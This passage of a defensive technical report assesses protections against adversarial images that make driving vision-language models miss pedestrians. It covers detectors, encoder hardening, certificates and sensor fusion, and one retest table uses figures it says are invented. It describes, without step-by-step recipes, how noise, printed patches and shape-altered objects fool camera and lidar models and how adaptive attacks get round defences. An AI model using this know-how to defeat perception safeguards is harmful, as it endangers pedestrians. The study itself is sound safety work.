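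PDA is also slow. With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, it took 15.5 seconds per image, compared with 4.5 seconds without the defence. A car at 30 km/h travels about 130 metres in 15.5 seconds. The fastest variant takes 5.5 seconds because it skips the smaller questions and only takes a vote among the answers to five reworded questions. In a separate comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, this variant raised accuracy under attack from 47.2% to 58.4%, a little over a third of the full version's gain. The full version is better suited to stored footage, where a delay of several seconds may not matter.

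Xu and colleagues tested PDA against adaptive attacks, using EoT to search for noise that works across many paraphrases, many sets of smaller questions, or both. PDA's accuracy stayed between 70% and 74%, compared with 75% under the ordinary attack.

These attacks appear to have been weak. The version that covered both random steps matched the real defence most closely, yet it did the least damage of the three. Even with a budget of 8/255, the ordinary attack left the undefended model with 39% accuracy. In *Robust CLIP*, a more thorough attack left LLaVA-1.5-7B with 2.9% at only 2/255, on questions from the same dataset. The clean accuracies were 86.2% and 74.5%, so the studies chose or scored the questions differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A stronger adaptive attack might therefore reduce PDA's accuracy much further.

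PDA also improved the results of commercial models on images altered with LLaVA as the surrogate. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, rose from 81% to 90%. The paper gives no scores for these models on unaltered images, so PDA may have helped GPT-5 answer the questions whether or not the noise had any effect.

### Flagging altered images

A detector flags a suspicious image so that the rest of the system can react, for example by slowing the car or asking an analyst to look, but it doesn't correct the model's answer. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) presents a detector based on CLIP-style models. These models don't generate written answers, so the method doesn't check the text that a driving model would produce.

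The detector compares each image with 70 fixed phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It condenses the similarity scores and related measurements into 43 numbers, which the researchers call a response profile. These numbers describe how strongly the image matches each category, whether related phrases get similar scores and how far the scores lie from those of clean images. They also measure how much the scores change when the software slightly shifts or blurs the image or adjusts its contrast. A small neural network then uses the profile to estimate whether someone has altered the image.

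Vashagh and Razavi-Far measure the detector's performance as the chance that it gives a randomly chosen altered image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. This chance was between 91% and 99.95% when the detector had trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on. It was at least 90% when the detector had trained only on projected gradient descent (PGD) and faced four other attacks, one of which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

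When the attack also took the detector into account, the result fell to between 76.9% and 86.0%. Four simpler detectors reached 61.7% to 78.4% under the same conditions. The study gives few details of the adaptive attack, so it's hard to judge how much further a determined attacker could lower these figures.

Even the better detectors can raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. In one test without an adaptive attacker, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images caught 92.85% of altered ones. If attackers alter one image in 1,000, this threshold flags about 51 images per 1,000, and about 50 of them are clean. A car that braked at every flag would be unusable, although an analyst might accept that many false alarms when reviewing important footage.

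Speed is less of a problem. The detector took about 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, and a car at 30 km/h travels 25 centimetres in that time. Skipping the shifted and blurred copies reduced this to 13 milliseconds, but those copies contributed more to the detector's accuracy than any other addition to the basic category scores.

None of the tests used driving scenes. The datasets consist mostly of small pictures of single objects, such as the 32×32-pixel images in CIFAR-10. The profile also describes the image as a whole, so it might hardly change under a selective attack that hides one distant pedestrian and preserves the rest of the encoding. Testing the detector against such an attack would be more useful for road safety than another test with noise that changes the main object.

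### NutVLM's masks and corrective prompts

NutVLM, a defence that Peng and colleagues published in February 2026, combines a detector with two kinds of repair. The detector reconstructs the image block by block and measures the errors. If the errors are concentrated in one connected area, it classifies the image as containing a patch, and NutVLM covers that area with grey. If the errors are spread out, it treats them as a sign of noise over the whole image, and NutVLM adds a few corrective tokens to the prompt.

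To choose these tokens, the software uses CLIP to compare the image with the question. If the similarity is below 0.2, it moves the question's vector in three small steps towards the encodings of randomly changed copies of the image, with a penalty that keeps the vector near its starting point. It then converts the adjusted vector into the nearest tokens in the driving model's vocabulary. The published example contains fragments such as "remncar" and a row of exclamation marks, so a person can't easily check what the correction means.

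This correction is based on the altered image. If the noise has made a street with a pedestrian resemble an empty one, the added tokens could reinforce the error unless the random changes weaken the noise first.

The table compares Dolphins with and without NutVLM on clean videos and at CADA's strongest noise level. The scores combine accuracy, wording and a grade from a language model. The averages are recalculated from the six published category scores.

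| Type of question | Clean, no defence | Clean, NutVLM | Strongest noise, no defence | Strongest noise, NutVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six categories | 45.0 | 46.8 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| Objects | 37.0 | 41.1 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| Detailed description | 39.0 | 38.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |

The paper reports an undefended average of 40.86 at the strongest noise level, which would put NutVLM almost one point ahead. But its category scores average 41.98, which puts NutVLM slightly behind. NutVLM's largest average gain was on clean videos, so much of its benefit is unrelated to attacks. Detailed descriptions, in which a model has to mention a pedestrian without being asked, got worse with NutVLM at every noise level.

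NutVLM did better against patches on pictures of traffic signs, where the average grade given by GPT-4o-mini rose from 52.5 to 56.3. Peng and colleagues claim an overall improvement of 4.89% in their summary, which is the sum of this gain (3.83 points) and the published average gain for noise (1.06 points). The two gains come from different tests with different scores, so their sum isn't meaningful.

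Peng and colleagues also tried six other attacks. NutVLM raised Dolphins' score from 40.3 to 45.9 under PGD but lowered it from 44.4 to 43.2 under the one-step attack FGSM.

The detector correctly classified 72% of CADA's driving images as clean, patched or noisy. If it mistakes a pedestrian in a patterned coat for a patch, the grey mask removes the person from the image. The scores don't measure this potentially dangerous error, so a tester should count how often the mask covers people in clean street images.

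The whole system processed 0.44 frames per second, compared with 0.46 without the prompt correction, so the correction adds only about a tenth of a second per frame. But each frame takes 2.3 seconds in total, and a car at 30 km/h travels 19 metres in that time. This is too slow to react to a pedestrian who steps into the road, although Peng and colleagues call the throughput high.

The paper calls CADA an adaptive attack, apparently because it is tailored to driving. However, Wang and colleagues published CADA a year before NutVLM, and the attack's altered images are fixed. An attacker who knows NutVLM could search for noise that keeps the reconstruction errors below the detector's published thresholds. Peng and colleagues report no test of such an attack.

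### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model itself. FARE, the method from *Robust CLIP*, applies it to the vision encoder alone. With φ₀ for the original encoder and φ for the new one, it looks for the φ that minimises the sum over all training images *x* of

max ‖φ(*z*) − φ₀(*x*)‖²,

where the maximum covers every image *z* that differs from *x* by at most ε at each colour value. Finding the maximum is itself an attack. For each training image, ten PGD steps look for the noise that moves the encoding furthest from the original. The training then adjusts the encoder to bring the attacked image's encoding back towards the original encoder's output for the clean image.

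The new encoder's output for clean images stays close to the old encoder's, so a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model. TeCoA, an older method, trains the encoder to assign the correct ImageNet category under attack. This distorts the encodings of things outside those categories more than the new method does, and LLaVA lost more accuracy on clean images with TeCoA's encoder than with the new one.

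Peng and colleagues consider adversarial training impractical for large VLMs because it requires too much computation. That objection is weaker if the developer trains only the encoder, since FARE needed about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The new encoder also adds no delay in use, because it is the same size as the old one.

The next table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original encoder and with encoders trained at two noise limits. The last row is the F1 score on POPE, the yes/no test of whether an object is present.

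| Test | Original encoder | FARE, trained at 2/255 | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs, clean | 74.5% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Same questions, noise of 2/255 | 2.9% | 34.9% | 40.7% |
| Same questions, noise of 4/255 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 30.5% |
| Object presence (F1), clean | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |

The last row matters most for missed people. Training at 4/255 lowered the object-presence score by 8 points on unattacked images. The score also reflects false reports and covers all kinds of objects, so the number of additional missed people is unknown. Before replacing the encoder, a developer should measure the hardened model's pedestrian detection on clean images, because it could miss more people in everyday driving than the attacks would have hidden.

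*Robust CLIP* used adaptive attacks, which had full access to the hardened encoder and calculated the noise through it. Targeted attacks that tried to make the model output a particular sentence at 4/255 succeeded in all 150 trials with the original encoder and in none with the encoder trained at 4/255. These attacks used 10,000 steps. They were much less successful with only 500, so a short attack could have made even the original encoder look safer than it was.

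The hardened model resisted attacks that tried to force an exact sentence, but at 4/255 it still lost more than half of its accuracy on ordinary questions. Making a model omit a pedestrian is probably easier than making it write an exact sentence, so the 0% success rate offers little reassurance about missed people.

In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, FARE reached 70.3% under attack and PDA reached 75.4%. The attack was probably weak, so these results don't establish which defence is stronger.

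FARE's training also covers only small changes to each pixel. In a test with jailbreak images, the hardened encoder kept the number of harmful answers near its normal level when pixel changes were limited to 32/255 or less, but not when the limit was 64/255. A printed patch can change pixels by almost the full range, far more than the training covers.

### Adjusting the prompt for each image

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes defences that train the model in advance from those that adapt it while it runs or leave its parameters unchanged. Many defences for CLIP from 2025 and 2026 avoid training in advance. CLIP classifies an image by choosing between categories described in words, and test-time prompt tuning adjusts the vectors of those descriptions separately for each image.

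It does so by making several changed copies of the image, called views, and looking for a prompt that makes the model's predictions more certain. The original method minimises the entropy *H*, a measure of uncertainty, of the average prediction *p̄*. This quantity splits into two parts,

*H*(*p̄*) = mean of *H*(*p*(*i*)) + mean of KL( *p*(*i*) ‖ *p̄* ),

where *p*(*i*) is the prediction for view *i* and KL measures how much it differs from the average. Minimising the whole expression therefore also pushes the views to agree.

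*R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removes the part that rewards agreement between views. If three views of an attacked image still indicate "person" and two indicate "empty road", rewarding agreement could move the correct predictions towards the wrong answer. Without that reward, the prediction for each view can become more confident independently, and R-TPT then gives more weight to the views it rates as reliable.

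In a comparison in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), an attack reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.1% to 0.6%. R-TPT raised accuracy to 60.0% under attack and to 71.2% on clean images. Test-time counterattack, introduced in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), adds the defender's own small perturbation to move the image away from its current encoding. It raised accuracy under attack to 35.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 54.7%.

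Later work tries to choose better views. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) uses the model's attention to preserve informative parts of the image, and reports 45.7% accuracy under attack on a set of mostly fine-grained classification tasks. *SS-TPT* (2026) rates the quality of each view so that a few are enough. This should save time, which matters because *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that R-TPT needs a lot of computation and memory.

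Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* lists R-TPT and test-time counterattack among the methods that rely on this assumption. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) warns that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around them. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing training-free defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. *ATAC* (2025) includes adaptive attacks in its tests but claims only "nontrivial robustness" against them, although it reports doing better than other test-time defences.

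Prompt tuning also doesn't fit directly into most VLMs. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so a better CLIP prompt has no effect on LLaVA's description. A developer could run CLIP as a separate check for people, but would have to test how well it detects small, distant pedestrians. A counterattack is easier to combine with a VLM because it changes the image, which the VLM can then take as input.

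### What a certificate promises

Even a strong adaptive attack can't prove that no better attack exists. Randomised smoothing can, within a limited range. The software makes many copies of the image, adds strong random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. For a yes/no question, suppose the winning answer has probability *p* under noise with standard deviation σ. No change to the original image smaller than

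*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can reverse that answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Xu and colleagues trace the certificate to work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), and the model reports the pedestrian in 99% of noisy copies. The radius *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. In an image of 336×336 pixels, changing every colour value by 1/255 moves the image a distance of 2.3, so the certificate doesn't cover even this faint change.

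A patch is usually much further outside the radius. A square panel one metre wide, seen from ten metres, covers about 17×17 pixels of such an image, or a quarter of a percent of the area. Changing each of its 867 colour values by half the range amounts to a change of 14.7, about 25 times the radius. A useful certificate against patches would have to assume a limit on the area the attacker can change, and hold for any change within that area.

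The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A σ of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, and noise that strong could hide a distant pedestrian in almost every copy. The most common answer would then be "no pedestrian", and the certificate would guarantee this wrong answer.

Smoothing is slow because the model must answer for every copy. At the 4.5 seconds per answer that Xu and colleagues measured for LLaVA, 100 copies would take seven and a half minutes on the same graphics card. Even 100 copies is a small sample, so the software has to use a cautious estimate of *p*, which makes the radius smaller. PDA was inspired by smoothing, but it varies the question rather than the image, so it provides no certificate against altered pixels.

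### Comparing the defences

None of these studies measured how many people a defence kept the model from missing, so the third column gives the closest available evidence. The table leaves out attacks that use misleading signs or supply false text with the image. These need their own defences, such as replacing the words on a sign or having the model describe the image before it receives the text.

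| Defence | Threat covered | Closest evidence on people | Cost | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Faint noise | None; could blur small figures | 1.8 points on clean driving videos; delay not reported | None reported |
| PDA | Noise over the whole image | Questions about everyday photographs | No clean loss on LLaVA-1.5-7B; 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5 on the 13B model | Yes, but probably weak |
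| Response profiles | Detects noise and slight shifts of pixels | None; tested on small pictures of objects | False alarms; about 30 milliseconds | Yes; performance fell to 76.9–86.0% |
| NutVLM | Noise and patches | Detailed descriptions of driving scenes got worse | No loss in the average clean score; prompt correction adds about 0.1 seconds | None reported |
| FARE encoder | Noise near the training limit | Object-presence score fell from 84.5 to 76.3 on clean images | 6.2 points on clean questions when trained at 4/255; no delay | Yes, with full access |
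| R-TPT | Noise against CLIP's choice of category | None | No clean loss on ImageNet; high computation and memory | Usually tested without one |
| Randomised smoothing | Any change within the certified radius | None | Strong noise can hide small figures; many model runs per answer | Unnecessary within the radius |

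## Catching a missed person elsewhere in the system, and testing again

None of these defences ensures that a VLM detects every person, so a safe system also needs another way to detect people and respond to them. A car might have a separate pedestrian detector, a lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), a radar or an emergency brake. For stored footage, a human might review the images. Such a safeguard helps only if the VLM can't overrule it and it still works when the VLM fails.

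### How driving systems divide control

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's driverless taxis use a VLM mainly for high-level "hints", for example about a police officer's hand signals, but it is too slow for real-time control and has too little spatial awareness by itself. A faster component combines camera, lidar and radar data for immediate reactions. A separate layer checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path risks a collision.

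With this design, a pedestrian whom the VLM misses should still appear in the lidar and radar data. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car, which is why Waymo doesn't leave such cases to the VLM.

It is less clear how independent the final check is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network called the World Decoder, which receives the output of both the VLM and the faster component. The decoder predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's path, and produces signals for checking that path. If the checking layer relies on these signals, an error in the decoder could affect both the path and the check. Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't specify in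 either post which sensor data it uses. The layer is also partly AI-based, so it may have weaknesses of its own.

NVIDIA pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", according to its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but doesn't explain there whether the checks can override the model. Both this and Mobileye's account of its separate safety checks are developers' descriptions, not test results. A buyer should ask which component can start braking and which can cancel it.

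### Voting over several frames

The easiest safeguard to add is comparing the VLM's answers over time. Suppose the software treats a crossing as empty only after the VLM has reported no pedestrian in five frames in a row. If the VLM misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the pedestrian in any given five consecutive frames is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

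A poster that makes the VLM miss a person in one frame will probably do the same in the next, because the two frames show almost the same view. Suppose the VLM misses the person in 20% of frames overall, but after each miss there is a 90% chance of another. The chance of five misses in a row is then 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or 13%, about 400 times higher than if the misses were independent (0.2⁵, or 0.03%).

Fernandez and colleagues measured runs of unsafe recommendations that averaged at least six frames, so a vote over three to five frames would end before the average run did. They conclude that such voting would fail, but they didn't test it.

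Part of the problem is how often the attack succeeded. Against Dolphins, it succeeded in 76% of frames across both scenarios, and 80% of the trials contained at least five successes in a row. If each trial had ten frames and the successes were independent, about 56% of trials would contain a run that long. A majority vote over five frames would be wrong 91% of the time if errors were independent and occurred in 76% of frames.

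Taking pictures faster doesn't solve the problem. At ten frames a second, five frames cover only half a second, so the car is in almost the same place for all of them. A longer voting period would outlast more attacks but could delay the response to a real change. Once the model has reported a pedestrian, it would be safer to keep them in memory until another sensor confirms that the space is empty. That doesn't help if the model never reports the pedestrian.

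### Safeguards that fail together

Adding a second model or sensor raises the same problem of independence. Suppose a VLM misses the pedestrian in 200 of 1,000 attacked frames, and a separate detector misses the pedestrian in 50. If the misses are independent, both should miss the pedestrian in about 10 frames. If a tester finds 40 such frames, the combination fails in 4% of cases instead of 1%. The detector misses 20% of the pedestrians that the VLM misses, but only about 1% of the others. The tester should report how many misses the two have in common, because this number can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

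The entries below are judgements about what could make a VLM and its safeguard fail at the same time.

| Safeguard | What it shares with the VLM | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Second VLM with the same encoder | Camera image and encoder | Noise or a patch computed on that encoder |
| Conventional pedestrian detector | Camera image | A patch optimised for both models |
| Lidar or radar with its own detector | No sensor data | A specially shaped object, or a separate attack on each sensor |
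| One network that combines all sensors | Camera image | A strong attack on the camera alone |
| Human who looks at the image | The image | Someone replacing the image, or the VLM choosing which images the human sees |

A second VLM with the same encoder is the weakest choice for catching a person the first one missed. A conventional detector is better, because attacks made for such detectors have had little effect on specially trained VLMs.

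The rule for combining the sensors' results also matters. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes systems that match lidar and camera detections if their boxes overlap enough. If the system accepts a pedestrian only when both sensors agree, hiding the pedestrian from the camera is enough to make the system miss them. If it accepts a detection from either sensor, the attacker has to fool both, but the car will also brake for false alarms from either.

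Many systems instead feed all the sensor data into one network, which learns how much weight to give each source. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five such camera-radar models, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. They altered the data from one sensor at a time, changing the camera images in eight ways (seven kinds of blur and the distortion from an extra lens) and the radar data in three.

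Altering the images severely reduced performance on both tasks, even at moderate strength, although the radar data was intact. Altering the radar data had much less effect, especially on object detection. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models depend heavily on the camera's dense detail and filter or give less weight to the sparse radar points. The alterations weren't optimised to mislead the models, and the scores cover all objects, so the rate of missed pedestrians under a targeted attack could be higher or lower. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues similarly attacked camera-lidar models through the camera alone. So a car with radar and lidar can still depend mostly on its camera.

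### Attacks on several sensors at once

A printed poster changes the colours a camera records but barely affects lidar, which records shapes. To fool both, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the shape of ordinary roadside objects such as traffic cones. Their software simulated how each small change in shape would affect the camera image and the lidar measurements, then searched for a shape that both the camera and lidar networks would miss. The attacker needed full knowledge of the models.

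The altered objects escaped detection in more than 91% of cases, and in about 75% when Cao and colleagues tried them on a different model. A 3D-printed version escaped a real lidar in 107 of 108 frames. In a small-scale setup with a real camera and lidar, it escaped both at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In a simulator, a car running the open-source driving system Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an unaltered one.

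A later paper, *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, reports that two small objects continuously hid a vehicle from a test car's camera, lidar and radar. In *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added digital noise to both camera and lidar data and report almost complete success against models that build an overhead map of the scene. Noise computed on one of these models also badly damaged the results of another with a very different design.

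These experiments hid objects and vehicles, not people. A poster can't change a pedestrian's shape, so hiding someone from lidar would probably require something worn or carried, or interference with the sensor itself. Lidar with its own detector should therefore be a strong safeguard against patches, misleading signs and false text, but the evidence is limited. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, and only a few examined combined sensors.

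An attacker can also exploit a car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes projecting a pattern for the camera while feeding false signals to the lidar, so that both detect an object that isn't there.

### Emergency braking and human review

An emergency braking system outside the VLM's control needs its own sensor data and its own connection to the brakes. If it reacts within 0.3 seconds and decelerates the car at 8 m/s², the car needs about 7 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 16 metres from 50 km/h. The system has to detect the pedestrian before the car is that close, and an acceleration command from the driving software must not cancel the braking.

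In 2021, Cao and colleagues doubted that emergency braking systems would prevent the crashes they had simulated. They cited research in which the systems in popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time, and noted that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. That figure is too old to describe current cars, so a tester should measure how well the braking system works in the actual product.

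Human review of stored footage can be very effective against faint noise, since the person remains visible to anyone who looks. It fails if reviewers look only at images in which the VLM reported someone, so they also need to see images it described as empty, ideally before reading the description.

Suppose a VLM describes 100,000 images as empty, but 0.5% of them contain a person. A random sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one of these images. If reviewers notice only four of every five missed people, their chance of catching at least one is 91%. But if an attacker has altered a single image, the sample has only a 0.6% chance of including it. Random checks are therefore likely to reveal a common failure but not a single targeted attack. A separate detector can help by selecting for review every image in which it finds a person and the VLM doesn't.

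### Repeating the test with the safeguards in place

After adding a defence, the tester should first repeat the original test on the same scenes, so that easier images can't explain a change in the results. The tester must then replace the original attack with an adaptive one. The percentages below are invented.

| Test on the same scenes | Before the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian missed, clean image | 4% | 5% |
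| Pedestrian missed, harmless poster | 6% | 7% |
| Pedestrian missed, original attack | 40% | 8% |
| Pedestrian missed, adaptive attack | Not applicable | 31% |
| Unnecessary braking on an empty street | 1% | 4% |

The defence appears to prevent four-fifths of the misses when tested against the original attack. The adaptive attack reduces that to less than a quarter, and the car brakes for no reason four times as often.

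The retest should cover altered pixels, printed patterns, words in the scene and supplied text, even if the developer changed only one part of the system. Retraining an encoder to resist noise, for example, could change how well it reads signs. The tester should also attack the safeguards and record which component first detected the pedestrian. An emergency brake that prevents every collision may keep the car safe in the tested scenes without making the VLM more robust.

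The next stage is closed-loop simulation. Waymo warns that in a replay of recorded data, the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. The recorded images don't react either. If the VLM reports a pedestrian late and the car brakes, the images still show the car approaching at its original speed, so the tester can't tell whether it would have stopped in time. In a closed loop, the tester can measure collisions, speed at impact, the closest distance to the pedestrian and unnecessary stops.

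The simulator must also apply the attack consistently to every sensor. If a specially shaped object changes only the simulated camera image, the lidar will detect it easily and the car will look safer than it is.

Testing on a closed course then shows whether the results hold with real light, sensors and brakes. The pedestrian dummy should reflect laser light and radio waves much as a person does, or the lidar and radar results will be misleading. The tester should run the complete system and then the VLM's driving software without its safeguards, at low speed and with a safety driver. Comparing the two runs shows how much the car's safety depends on the safeguards.

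### What zero misses in 300 trials shows

Suppose the system passes 300 independent trials without missing anyone. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

At a miss rate of 1%, that chance is just under 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Showing in the same way that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials. Even a rate just under 1% could be too high, since it would mean almost 100 misses if 10,000 cars passed the same hostile poster.

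The 300 trials must be separate approaches, preferably at many different places. If they are 300 frames from 30 approaches, and the correlation between frames from the same approach is 0.5, they contain about as much information as 55 independent trials. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 5%.

This pass mark can also reject a good system. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, has a 78% chance of missing someone at least once in 300 trials. A developer might be tempted to repeat the test until the system passes, but a system with a true rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. A better plan is to fix a larger number of trials in advance and allow a few misses. For example, one miss in 473 trials also supports a limit of about 1%. The final scenes should be new to the developer, who could otherwise adjust the system to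 them.

The calculation covers only attacks and conditions like those in the trials. If all 300 trials used printed patterns, the result sets no upper limit on the miss rate for misleading signs, which could still cause a miss in 90% of attempts. More trials with the same patterns wouldn't change that. An attacker can also keep searching until an attack works, rather than picking one at random from the tester's list. A test report should therefore give the miss rate together with the attacks tested, the attacker's access and the effort spent on the search.

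### What the rules require in 2026

The main new international rules for driverless cars require broad safety testing but aren't yet in force. UN News (2026) reported their adoption in June 2026. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. But a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still calls the regulation a draft. It takes effect only if no more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months, so it can't be in force before late January 2027.

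A parallel Global Technical Regulation applies only once countries write it into national law, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the regulation's main requirements as simulation, track and road tests, a documented safety case, and monitoring after cars go on sale. The United States planned to publish the draft for public comment, and China has its own version with more detailed provisions.

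According to GlobalAutoRegs, both sets of UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. CTV News reports that the rules don't cover driver-assistance systems. AUTOCRYPT says manufacturers must manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. The published summaries mention no required test with adversarial images and no maximum rate of missed pedestrians. A manufacturer could include such a test in its safety case, and an approval authority could ask for one.

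Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more specific. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers of high-risk AI systems must address where appropriate, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so they may not yet apply to a given product. They largely don't apply to cars, which EU vehicle law covers separately. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a military buyer who wants these tests would have to require them another way, such as in the purchase contract.
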